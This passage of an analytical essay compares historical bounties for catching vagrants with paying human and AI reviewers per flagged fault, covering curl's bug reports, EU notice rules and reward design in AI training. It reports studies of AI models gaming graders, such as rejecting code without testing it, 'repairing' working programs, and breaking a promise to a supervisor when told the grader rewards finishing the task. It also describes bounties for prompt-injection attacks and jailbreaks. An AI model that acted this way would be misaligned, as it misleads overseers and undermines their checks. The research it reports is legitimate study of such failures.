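The last row comes from a free service in which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source software for flaws. On 5 November it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned of. The project had recently raised its standard for low-severity flaws, which reduced the number of confirmed vulnerabilities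 by a few. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

This is over-capture, and it looks a lot like relabelling, yet curl paid nobody for these reports. A bounty hunter can earn $500 by calling a bug a vulnerability, but human reporters and AI models evidently also misjudge which bugs are vulnerabilities when there is no reward.

Good reports can take longer to check than bad ones. Looking up an invented function takes a minute, but assessing a real bug that attackers could exploit only in unlikely circumstances takes hours. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in engineer time, about 400 times as much as the scan. Different people also run the same tools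 and report the same flaw.

In the spring, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. In October the team decided to handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, partly so that outsiders could help check them.

Reports from people who check their own findings are much less of a burden. Engineers at Aisle, a security firm, spent about a year pointing AI tools at curl, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group had found. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the skilled people behind the tools and says the project had "nothing but positive experiences" with them. An audit like this puts the firm's name on every report, so a bad one can hurt its reputation even when nobody charges a fee.

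A contributor to an open-source program could slip in a flaw and have a friend report it for the bounty, much as people raised coyotes to collect the bounty on their ears. This is unlikely to explain the flood of reports, because many of the flaws are old. A developer of HAProxy, another open-source program, commented under Stenberg's April post that some of the bugs people were now reporting in HAProxy had been in the code for more than ten years.

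### Other bounties change their terms

The fund that had paid curl's rewards stopped taking new submissions in the spring of 2026, after paying out more than $1.5 million since 2012. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and repairing them. Four-fifths of the fund's money had gone to finders. Node.js, which had relied on the fund since 2016, then paused its bounty. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* attributes the pause to the lost money, so it is not evidence that Node.js was overwhelmed by bad reports.

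In May 2026, before it closed anything, Google cut rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, raised them for Android, and asked for short reports with concrete proof that the bug exists. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, it still expected to pay more in total than its record $17.1 million of 2025. The firms that run bounties for others are using AI to filter reports before a person sees them. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes such tools at HackerOne, whose chief executive also said that AI-assisted reports had been getting better.

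AI companies also pay bounties, both for failures of their models' safety measures and for ordinary security flaws. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems, such as hidden text on a web page that makes an AI agent leak its user's data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and OpenAI gives the example of one that merely makes the model use rude language. This exclusion prevents a good deal of over-capture, because without it anyone could claim rewards for trivial failures.

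The half-the-time rule makes reports easy to check because OpenAI can rerun an attack, whereas a justice could not ask a constable to repeat an arrest. Suppose OpenAI runs a submitted attack twenty times and pays if it works at least ten times. An attack that works one time in ten would pass this test less than once in 100,000 tries, but one that works exactly half the time would fail about four times in ten. Anthropic's security bounty similarly pays nothing for a report that is not detailed enough to reproduce (Anthropic).

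The companies pay more for reports of the most dangerous failures, but accept them from fewer people. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its bounty for jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards would become a permanent private programme, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for similar findings and began with researchers from an earlier round. Unlike the vagrancy reward, these bounties are open only to people the company chooses, which limits how many reports it has to check.

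### Unpaid notices in the European Union

European law deals with the same problem on social media and online marketplaces without paying anyone to report violations. Under the Digital Services Act, anybody can send a platform a notice about illegal content. Article 22 gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise, accuracy and independence from the platforms. They must publish a report on their notices at least once a year. If a platform finds that a flagger has sent many inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it tells the regulator, which can suspend the organisation's status during an investigation and then revoke it.

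A trusted flagger may have a stake in what it reports. A trade association, for example, reports counterfeit goods for its members' benefit, and it could interpret the law as broadly as any constable. But it gains nothing merely from having a notice accepted, so it has no reason to plant a counterfeit to report. It also has a reputation with the regulator to lose, and the platform doesn't have to collect a fine from it.

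Article 23 covers everyone who sends notices. If someone often sends notices that are "manifestly unfounded", the platform must, after a warning, stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must consider how many bad notices the person sent, what share of their total these made up, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Fifty baseless notices out of 60 therefore count much more heavily against a sender than 50 out of 5,000. Platforms must publish the number of these suspensions and, separately, the number of notices sent by trusted flaggers.

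Suspension is easy for a platform to impose, but it works only if the person can't come back under another name. curl banned people who sent it invented reports, and Stenberg found that bans and HackerOne's reputation scores were not enough while money was on offer. A rule like Article 23 would have helped curl in 2025, when the reports described functions that did not exist. It would do little about the 36 real bugs that Anthropic's scanner flagged as vulnerabilities, because none of those reports was manifestly unfounded and somebody still had to read them all.

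## AI models rewarded for finding faults

The scanner that reported 36 ordinary bugs to curl as vulnerabilities earned nothing for doing so, and an AI model could not spend a bounty. In reinforcement learning, engineers "reward" a model by having a program score its output and use the score to adjust the model. The model receives nothing it can keep, and it may contain no representation of the scoring.

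### How a score changes a model

A language model writes by picking one piece of text after another, with probabilities that depend on billions of internal numbers. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the training program gives the model the same task several times, scores each attempt and compares that score with the group's average. It then adjusts the internal numbers slightly to make attempts like the above-average ones more likely and those like the below-average ones less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the program leaves the numbers unchanged.

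A reward can therefore strengthen only what the model already does now and then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this in a formula inspired by population genetics. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share *π* of attempts, and those attempts score *A* above the average, measured against the spread of scores in the group. In each round of training, the behaviour's weight (on a logarithmic scale) grows by

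*k* × *π* × *A*

where *k* is a constant that depends on the training recipe. *A* shrinks as the behaviour spreads, because the average catches up with it. If attempts with the behaviour score *g* higher than attempts without it, *A* equals (1 − *π*) × *g*. A trick that appears in 1 per cent of attempts therefore gains weight about 25 times more slowly than an equally profitable one that appears in half of them.

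A constable could get the idea of bribing a beggar just from reading the statute, but training can reinforce a similar trick in a model only after the model has produced it in one of its attempts, by accident or by reasoning.

### Three scoring rules

Take ten posts again, three of which break the rules, and suppose a reviewing model makes four attempts at them:

| Attempt | Flags | Correct flags | 1 point per flag | 1 point per upheld flag | Same, minus 1 per wrong flag |
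|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 | −4 |
| Average | | | 5.5 | 2.25 | −1 |

With one point per flag, C and D score above the average and become more likely. The average then rises, C falls below it, and the model ends up flagging everything. The reward doesn't depend on whether a post breaks the rules. A model that reviews a long program isn't limited to ten flags, and could keep inventing faults until it ran out of space.

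With one point per upheld flag and an accurate check, C and D tie. Training would push the model towards flagging freely, but would not favour seven flags over ten. If the check sometimes upholds wrong flags, D scores higher, and training would reinforce any type of wrong flag that the check tends to accept.

Once each wrong flag deducts a point, A scores highest. B also beats the average at first, because D's low score reduces the average, but B loses this advantage as attempts like C and D disappear. The model would then have perfect precision and a recall of one in three. An attempt that flagged exactly the three bad posts would score 3 and beat A, so the model could still learn to review well, provided such attempts occur often enough.

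A model that starts out bad at spotting violations may never improve. If most of its flags are wrong and lose points, an attempt with no flags scores zero and beats nearly all the others. Training may then teach the model to flag nothing, after which every attempt scores the same and learning stops. Engineers can prevent this by also deducting points for missed violations, but only on posts where they know the right answer.

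Deductions are easier to apply to models than to people, because a program can subtract any number of points without collecting a debt. Checking only a sample of flags also works better in training. The luck that made the careful reviewer's pay unpredictable slows a model's learning, but it mostly averages out over many thousands of attempts.

### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

OpenAI trained an early model of this kind, CriticGPT, to comment on faults in code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which belongs to the GPT-4 generation.

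Most of CriticGPT's training material contained planted bugs. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle errors and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict their overall ratings, and the predicted rating was CriticGPT's reward. Their instructions were to prefer critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, so CriticGPT was rewarded more for the overall quality of a critique than for each bug it reported.

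CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The researchers also trained models only to detect whether somebody had tampered with the code. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54 per cent of the time.

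But the models also invented more bugs and made more petty complaints than the contractors did, though CriticGPT did both less than ChatGPT. Models that invented more problems also tended to catch more real ones.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the model. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's predicted rating for every passage it criticised, and chose the critique with the highest total. This was in effect a reward per flag, applied to finished critiques. As they raised the bonus, the average critique went from two flagged passages to five, covering more of the real problems but also including more false ones. They do not know which setting is best for training other models.

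Without the bonus, CriticGPT was much more precise than ordinary ChatGPT but sometimes less comprehensive. A deduction for wrong flags should have roughly this effect, but ChatGPT had also had more training, so the reward may not be the only reason for the difference. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

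### From planted faults to natural ones

A reviewer trained on planted faults may learn only what kinds of fault people tend to plant. McAleese and colleagues tested for this with errors that ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already spotted. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of these cases, against more than 80 per cent for planted bugs. CriticGPT also did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted.

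Some of the skill did carry over to natural bugs, on which CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both kinds of bug. The researchers suspect that contractors who had no known bug to look for disagreed too often about which critique was better.

The natural bugs in this test were also fairly easy, since somebody had already found them. A harder test used ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem in one of these, contractors who read the critique rated the answer substantially lower 24 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for contractors who gave a second opinion without a critique. The critic therefore seems to have found faults that people had missed, although contractors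 may have accepted some that weren't real. About three-quarters of its reports made no large difference to the rating.

### Points for proof

Newer work on code has avoided planting faults where automatic tests can show whether a program is correct. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter on 20,000 programs that AI models had written for programming contests. The contest tests showed that 85 per cent of the programs were wrong. Arbiter can run code before it accepts or rejects a program.

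The researchers first based the reward only on the model's verdict. Because most of the programs were wrong, the model could score well by mostly rejecting them without testing anything. Its tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once. Its training score rose, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent.

They then moved most of the reward to evidence. For a faulty program, Arbiter could earn:

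- 0.05 for rejecting it
- 0.05 for supplying a working generator, a short program that prints a test input
- 0.10 if that input is legal under the contest's rules
- 0.75 if the input makes the faulty program fail
- 0.05 for naming the right type of failure.

Correctly accepting a good program earned 1.00. A rejection without proof earned a twentieth as much as one with proof, and the written explanation earned nothing because the system had no way to score it. Arbiter could not gain by planting a fault in its own copy of the program, because a separate judge tried Arbiter's input on the original.

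After training, Arbiter could make 63 per cent of the faulty programs fail, up from 41 per cent. It also correctly judged 87 per cent of programs in a mixed set of good and faulty ones, up from 71 per cent. Some older test sets contain only faulty programs, so a model that rejects everything gets a perfect score for its verdicts on them.

Deng and colleagues also tried deducting half a point whenever the model accepted a faulty program. They report precision and recall for acceptances. The same figures, turned round to describe rejections, give these results for 630 hard programs, of which 420 were faulty:

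| | No deduction | Half-point deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 374 | 389 |
| Faulty programs accepted | 46 | 31 |
| Good programs rejected | 49 | 78 |
| Precision of rejections | 88% | 83% |
| Recall | 89% | 93% |

The deduction caught 15 more faulty programs and produced 29 more wrong flags. The final version of Arbiter did without it.

Two-thirds of these programs were faulty, which makes the precision look better than it would in most real work. If only one program in ten were faulty and Arbiter still rejected 49 in 210 good programs, only about 30 per cent of its rejections would be right. The judge can filter out unproven rejections by comparing the program's output with a correct solution, but a company reviewing new software seldom has one.

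Reviews of ordinary changes to software are harder to score, because a good review can take many forms. *Sphinx* (2026) describes a reviewing model whose reward comes from a checklist based on a reference review, and shrinks if the model's review is too long. According to the paper, an AI judge without a checklist would be easy to game. The length penalty is a crude substitute for penalizing wrong flags, because correct comments add length too. The model presumably gets no reward for finding a real fault that the reference review missed.

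Length penalties can also make a reviewer less thorough. When Deng and colleagues continuously applied one to Arbiter, its median number of steps per program fell from ten to seven, and its success rate at breaking faulty programs fell from 62.3 to 59.1 per cent. They decided to switch the penalty on and off during training instead.

### When the check is wrong

Reviewing models are often checked by another model. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) describes one that tells good code-review comments from bad ones with about 75 per cent accuracy. How much harm its errors do in training depends on whether they follow a pattern.

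*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites research in which models learned nearly as well as usual when up to 15 per cent of their scores were wrong at random. Automatic tests, however, make the same mistake every time. An audit of two public sets of programming tasks found that 25 to 28.5 per cent of the tasks it examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Such a task rewards that solution whenever a model submits it, much as a justice who upheld every arrest made in a barn would have taught constables to search barns. Yet in the paper's own experiment the model did not collect more of these rewards as training went on, and it still improved. Perhaps it produced the wrong answers too rarely for the rewards to reinforce them.

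It also matters which way the check errs. Let *p* be the share of a model's flags that are correct, *u* the share of correct flags that the check upholds, and *w* the share of wrong flags that it upholds. The share of rewards that go to correct flags is then

*p* × *u* / (*p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × *w*).

*OS-Themis* (2026) uses this reasoning for a model that judges whether AI agents have completed tasks on a computer. If a beginner's flags are right one time in ten, a check that upholds 90 per cent of correct flags and 10 per cent of wrong ones gives half its rewards to wrong flags. A stricter check that upholds 80 per cent of correct flags and 5 per cent of wrong ones gives 36 per cent of its rewards to wrong flags. The paper therefore favours strictness, up to the point where rewards become so rare that the model hardly learns.

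*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a small checking model that approved nearly all correct programs but too many wrong ones, and gave poor training rewards. The experiment included only one training run per checker, so something other than the wrong approvals may have made the rewards poor.

### Serving the grader

A model rewarded when a check accepts its flags may learn to find faults, or it may learn to predict which flags the check will accept. The two strategies produce different flags only where the check makes mistakes.

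Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the work, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. For example, a model could reward hack by skipping difficult tests out of learned habit, without any notion of a grader.

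Their method resembles the test for Carl, the moderator who flagged whatever the software highlighted, which is to change the highlighting and see whether his flags change with it. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and manuals about what different authorities want, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy read that the grader prefers one thing and the developer another, and the other copy read the reverse. If each copy then does what it read that the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

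They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

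The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In 14 coding tests with trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the versions also sided more with the grader as training went on. Their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap on one coding choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in another model trained to cheat, which was based on Kimi K2.5.

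In December 2026 the pseudonymous blogger vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* finding no such effect when applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model reward-seeking, or at least not enough for this test to detect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tried, which did not include reviewing.

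If a reviewing model did become reward-seeking, the harm would occur where the check's rulings differ from what the company wants. For example, if the check upheld every flag on a photograph of a wound, the model would flag the doctor's photograph even if it could infer that the rule was never meant for doctors. Seeded items would reveal this only if their answers came from someone who disagreed with the check's rulings.

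Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It breaks the change in a trait's frequency down into separate training pressures that researchers can measure. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

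A model trained to review code, contracts and social media posts can earn points on all three by working out what the checker will uphold, while looking for loops that run once too often earns points only on code. Engineers who train a model on more kinds of material to make it a better reviewer might therefore also make it more reward-seeking.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Models can also check too little. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Part of doing the job well was noticing that the result was dangerous, but nobody scored the agents for finding faults during the experiment.

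In the main task, AI agents had to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to write a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and spent no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflicted, because 28 patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

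The teams' programs missed many more patients than the single agent's did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's recall was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker models. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer of its failures, and agents that did notice one often treated it as somebody else's job. Differences in testing, noticing failures and fixing them accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage.

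Extra review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review each other and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably work either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements helped most. Together, these changes raised recall by about 32 points over an ordinary team, and a safety lead alone raised it by about 26.

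These gains may partly reflect a greater willingness to treat patients. Treating a patient in this task amounts to raising a flag, and the safety score counts only recall, so a program that treated all 100 patients, at $4,000 each, would have scored perfectly. But teams with a safety lead also tested more, noticed more of the harm and tried more often to fix it. Together, these changes statistically account for about three-quarters of the lead's effect. The written requirements raised recall with hardly any change in testing, apparently by making the agents more cautious.

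The pattern was weaker in a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles. Teams also did worse than single agents there, by 3 to 17 points, but differences in testing, noticing and fixing did not explain the gap as clearly, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams running on an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, above the level of a single agent. All the agents were Claude models. Another Claude model judged from the sepsis transcripts what each agent had tested or ignored, and it had each run's outcome beforehand.

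## Does the comparison hold? The argument premise by premise

Srinivasan's teams of agents missed too much, and nobody had rewarded them for finding faults. The vagrancy rewards suggest the opposite danger for reviewers who earn something from each flag. An opponent of such pay could turn that history into an argument with six premises:

1. The captor's income rises with the number of captures.
2. The definition of the offence is vague.
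3. The captor can create or invite offences cheaply.
4. Whoever checks the captures does it poorly, or gains by approving them.
5. The person caught can't contest the capture.
6. Other people bear the cost of a wrong capture.

Therefore captures multiply and lose their value.

The reward gives the captor a reason to make more captures, and a vague definition or a ready supply of offences lets him make them without finding more real offenders. A careful checker, a prisoner who contests the capture or a financial penalty for mistakes might each stop him, so the argument also depends on the absence of these safeguards.

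A flag has value because it changes the odds that a post breaks the rules. In the earlier batch of 10,000 posts, the careful reviewer flagged 80 per cent of the violations and 1 per cent of the good posts, so a flag from her multiplied the odds by 80. The loose reviewer flagged 95 per cent of the violations and 20 per cent of the good posts, so a flag from him multiplied the odds by less than five. A flag from someone who flags everything leaves the odds unchanged, so it has no value. A flag on a staged violation is correct but still worthless, because the site would have been just as well off if nobody had planted the post.

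Rewards can cause harm even if not all six premises are true. "Guerrilla killed in combat" is a much clearer category than "vagrant", but the Colombian rewards still led to murder because the army mostly checked its own reports.

### When an old case bears on a new one

Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some people take as a sign that Mars could support life. The lakes resemble present-day Mars more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but they are better evidence about the ancient planet because cold counts against life.

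The entry describes two tests proposed by the philosopher Paul Bartha. First, the old case must show a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the result we expect to see again. Second, the new case must not differ on any point that this connection depends on.

The vagrancy rewards do only moderately well on the first test. A reward gives officers an obvious reason to make bad arrests, but they also made bad arrests when a magistrate simply sent them out. The same statute applied throughout England, so there is no county without the reward to use as a comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar problem in its review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Some of the writers concede that they have only one case and can't know what would have happened otherwise. Hatz still thinks such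 comparisons can yield warnings, because a warning requires less similarity between the cases than copying a policy does.

Two methods from the study of foreign policy help to keep people from giving a vivid story too much weight. The political scientists George and Bennett describe one, asking the same questions about every case, which its inventors hoped would stop leaders from relying on a single precedent. War on the Rocks explains the other, by Neustadt and May, in which decision-makers list the similarities and differences as soon as someone brings up an analogy.

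A modest conclusion also needs less support than a bold one. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. He thought lightning would probably be attracted to metal points too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The history of vagrancy rewards can justify little more than an experiment here. A website considering paying per flag could pay one group of reviewers that way and another group a wage, then compare the number of false alarms.

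### Four captors compared

The table puts each premise to the constable and to the three modern kinds of reviewer, under the terms on which they usually work.

| Premise | Constable | Labeller | Public reporter | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises with captures | Partly. The law promised 5s. or 10s., but Middlesex captors got it for about one arrest in five. | Rarely. Most earn a wage or a fee per task, whatever they decide. | Yes. New York pays a quarter of each fine, and software bounties pay for each flaw. | Depends on the score. A point per flag has this effect, but deductions can cancel it. |
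| The offence is vague | Yes. Almost any poor stranger could fail to give "a good account". | Often. Spam is usually clear, but "graphic" is a matter of judgment. | Varies. Three minutes of idling is exact, but people disagree about which bugs are vulnerabilities. | Varies. A test can show that a program fails, but not that a post is offensive. |
| The captor can create offences cheaply | Yes. A small bribe or a false oath was enough, though the evidence for bribes is thin. | Rarely. The site chooses what she sees. | Varies. A chatbot can invent a bug in minutes, but an idling report needs a real truck. | Partly. It can invent faults freely, but can plant them only if it can edit what it reviews. |
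| The check is weak, or gains from approving | Yes. One justice asked mainly about settlement, and parishes saved money on removals. | Varies. Some checkers know the rules well, and others defer to software. | Mostly no. A tribunal or the program's own maintainers decide, though New York keeps most of each fine. | Varies. Running the code is a strong check, and asking a second model is a weaker one. |
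| The person caught can't contest it | Mostly yes. Few vagrants could afford a defence, and carts soon took many of them away. | Varies. A user can appeal only if she hears of the removal and the site allows it. | No. Companies can watch the video and defend themselves, though often months later. | Yes in training, where nobody speaks for the post. In use, a programmer can disagree. |
| Others bear the cost of a mistake | Yes. The prisoner lost her liberty, and the county paid. | Mostly. The user loses her post, though a labeller with many errors may lose a bonus. | Mostly. Companies and maintainers lose time, and an honest but mistaken reporter loses only his own. | Yes in use. In training, engineers can deduct points. |

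New York's idling programme looks the most like the vagrancy reward, since both pay private persons by statute for catching offenders in the street. But it differs on the most important points, because the rule is exact, the evidence is on video and the accused can answer. The curl bounty looks nothing like the vagrancy reward but shared more of its faults than the idling programme does, because people could invent bugs with almost no effort and lost nothing when the maintainers rejected their reports.

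A labeller on an ordinary wage is the least like a constable. If her site started paying her per flag, the first premise would become true and she would probably flag too many borderline posts, though she still couldn't easily stage violations.

For the AI model, nearly every answer depends on its engineers. They choose the score, the check and the penalty for mistakes, and they can change all three between training runs, whereas Parliament left the vagrancy rates unchanged for eighty years.

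### Where the modern reviewer differs

A labeller with a fixed queue can't seek out posts to flag. Suppose a site has 1,000 labellers and hands out posts at random. If a labeller plants a violation, it has a one in 1,000 chance of landing in her own queue, so at 10 cents a flag she would have to plant 1,000 posts to earn 10 cents on average. The queue also limits her pay, because she can't flag more posts than it contains. A bounty reporter picks his own targets and has no such limit.

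Flags are also much easier to recheck than arrests were, because a site can show the same post to several people, whereas nobody could rerun an arrest. Suppose two other careful reviewers, paid a wage, read only the 179 posts that the first careful reviewer flagged, and the site keeps a flag if at least one of them agrees. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, about 77 of her 80 correct flags survive and only about two of her 99 wrong ones. The extra 358 readings raise her precision from 45 to about 97 per cent.

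The site has to combine the extra readings properly. If three reviewers each read the whole batch and the site treats a post as a violation when even one of them flags it, it catches 99 of the 100 violations but also collects about 294 wrong flags. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which pools repeated readings of computer code in this way, gives a false-positive rate beside every recall figure.

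The calculation also depends on independent mistakes, and copies of one AI model don't make them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and measured how far their errors coincided. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, together they carry about as much information as

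*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about three and a half. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

Two versions of one model that differed only in the randomness in their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. By the formula, any number of such versions would be worth fewer than three independent judges. Exact copies with the same instructions would presumably be worth less.

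If a correlation of 0.56 also applied to flags, a second reader would repeat about 56 of the careful reviewer's 99 wrong flags, whereas an independent one would repeat about one. Using models from several companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more of their errors, but Hossain and colleagues found leading models from different companies about as closely correlated as models from the same one. Both studies and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their remaining mistakes, though nobody has established why.

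The constable was under tighter control than his successors in one respect, because an angry crowd could make a bad arrest unpleasant for him. This was a crude restraint, since the crowd presumably protected impostors too. A moderator works out of sight, and the user who loses a post doesn't know her name. Somebody who films a truck for three minutes is more exposed than the moderator, because he has to stand near the driver.

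The last difference concerns intention. A constable who bribed a beggar knew what he was doing, whereas training can give a model a similar habit with no such decision. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained models to repair programs that each had one faulty line, and rewarded a repair if the program then passed its tests. Nobody paid the models for reporting faults. The researchers also asked them to debug 1,512 programs that were already correct. Before training, the smallest model left 31 per cent of these alone. Afterwards it left only 19 per cent alone, and two larger models also became more inclined to "repair" working code. (Many of the needless changes were harmless, and the trained models actually broke somewhat fewer of the correct programs.)

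The lack of correct programs in training can't fully explain why these models edited programs that had no fault. The researchers next based a third of the reward on whether the edits fixed the fault and how many of the changed lines were needed for the repair. They again trained the three models only on faulty programs of the same kind, and the models now left 46 to 52 per cent of correct programs alone.

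A threat of dismissal or a signed promise might have stopped a dishonest constable, but neither would have worked here. The engineers had to change the score, which was enough to reverse the habit but not to remove it.

### Was the abuse too rare to teach anything?

Rogers found that bounty-hunting was "never pervasive", and he is probably right about the middle of the eighteenth century. A defender of pay per flag could reasonably ask why anyone should plan around it. The vagrancy rewards alone would justify a small trial and some suspicion, but hardly a rule against paying per flag. The case for expecting trouble rests more on Colombia and curl, where the records are much better.

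A low rate of abuse among constables also doesn't guarantee a low rate of bad flags. A constable had to walk each prisoner to a justice, which limited how many rewards a dishonest one could claim. Online, one person can submit a large share of all the flags. Suppose 99 careful reviewers and one cheat each receive a batch like the earlier one, and the cheat flags every post. The careful reviewers submit 17,721 flags between them and the cheat submits 10,000. The cheat then accounts for 36 per cent of the flags and, at 10 cents each, receives 36 per cent of the pay.

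And over-capture doesn't need a cheat. An honest reviewer who applies a broad rule to the letter is enough.

### Did the magistrates show how to contain it?

Middlesex justices could refuse to pay a reward, and the system does not seem to have got out of control while they were doing so. A site could copy them by promising reviewers a bonus and letting a manager decide who deserves it.

Only a small share of arrests earned a reward, so the justices (or the constables' own reluctance to ask) kept the total down. But we can't tell from this whether the justices refused the right claims. If they refused good and bad captures alike, they were in effect offering a smaller reward, which discourages honest captors as well as dishonest ones. Random refusals would restrain an AI model even less, because they mostly average out in training.

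Good discretion also takes time. According to Rogers, Middlesex passed about 758 vagrants a year in the early 1760s, or roughly two a day. He defends the justices' record in those years but thinks the weaknesses of their system showed once numbers and prices rose later in the century. A moderator in India may get through 1,500 items in a shift, and a manager who had to judge each of her flags would soon stop giving them much thought.

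A better option for an automatic check is to inspect it before any reward depends on it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an audit of programming tests that took few resources and was done before training began. It ranked the tasks fairly accurately by how much wrong work the tests would later reward, with a correlation of 0.80. No one could have audited a justice this way, because his ruling on one beggar was a poor guide to his ruling on another.

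### Would too little be found without a reward?

This objection is better than the other two, and good evidence supports it. The Old Bailey tried about two-thirds more alleged highway robbers when the extra £100 was on offer, and New Yorkers reported tens of thousands of idling trucks while the police wrote almost no tickets.

The objection is stronger when the finder has to go out and look. Few people will stand beside a truck without pay. A labeller already has the posts in front of her, and her employer can pay for her time and use seeded items to check that she reads them. That gives her a reason to read carefully without rewarding her for flagging. So the objection supports bounties for the public, especially where the rule is exact and the check is good, much more than it supports paying employees per flag.

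Even a successful bounty can steer people away from work that pays less. Clayton and Shoemaker quote testimony from 1735 that a bailiff who caught thieves had declined to pursue a housebreaker because "there was but forty Pound for taking him".

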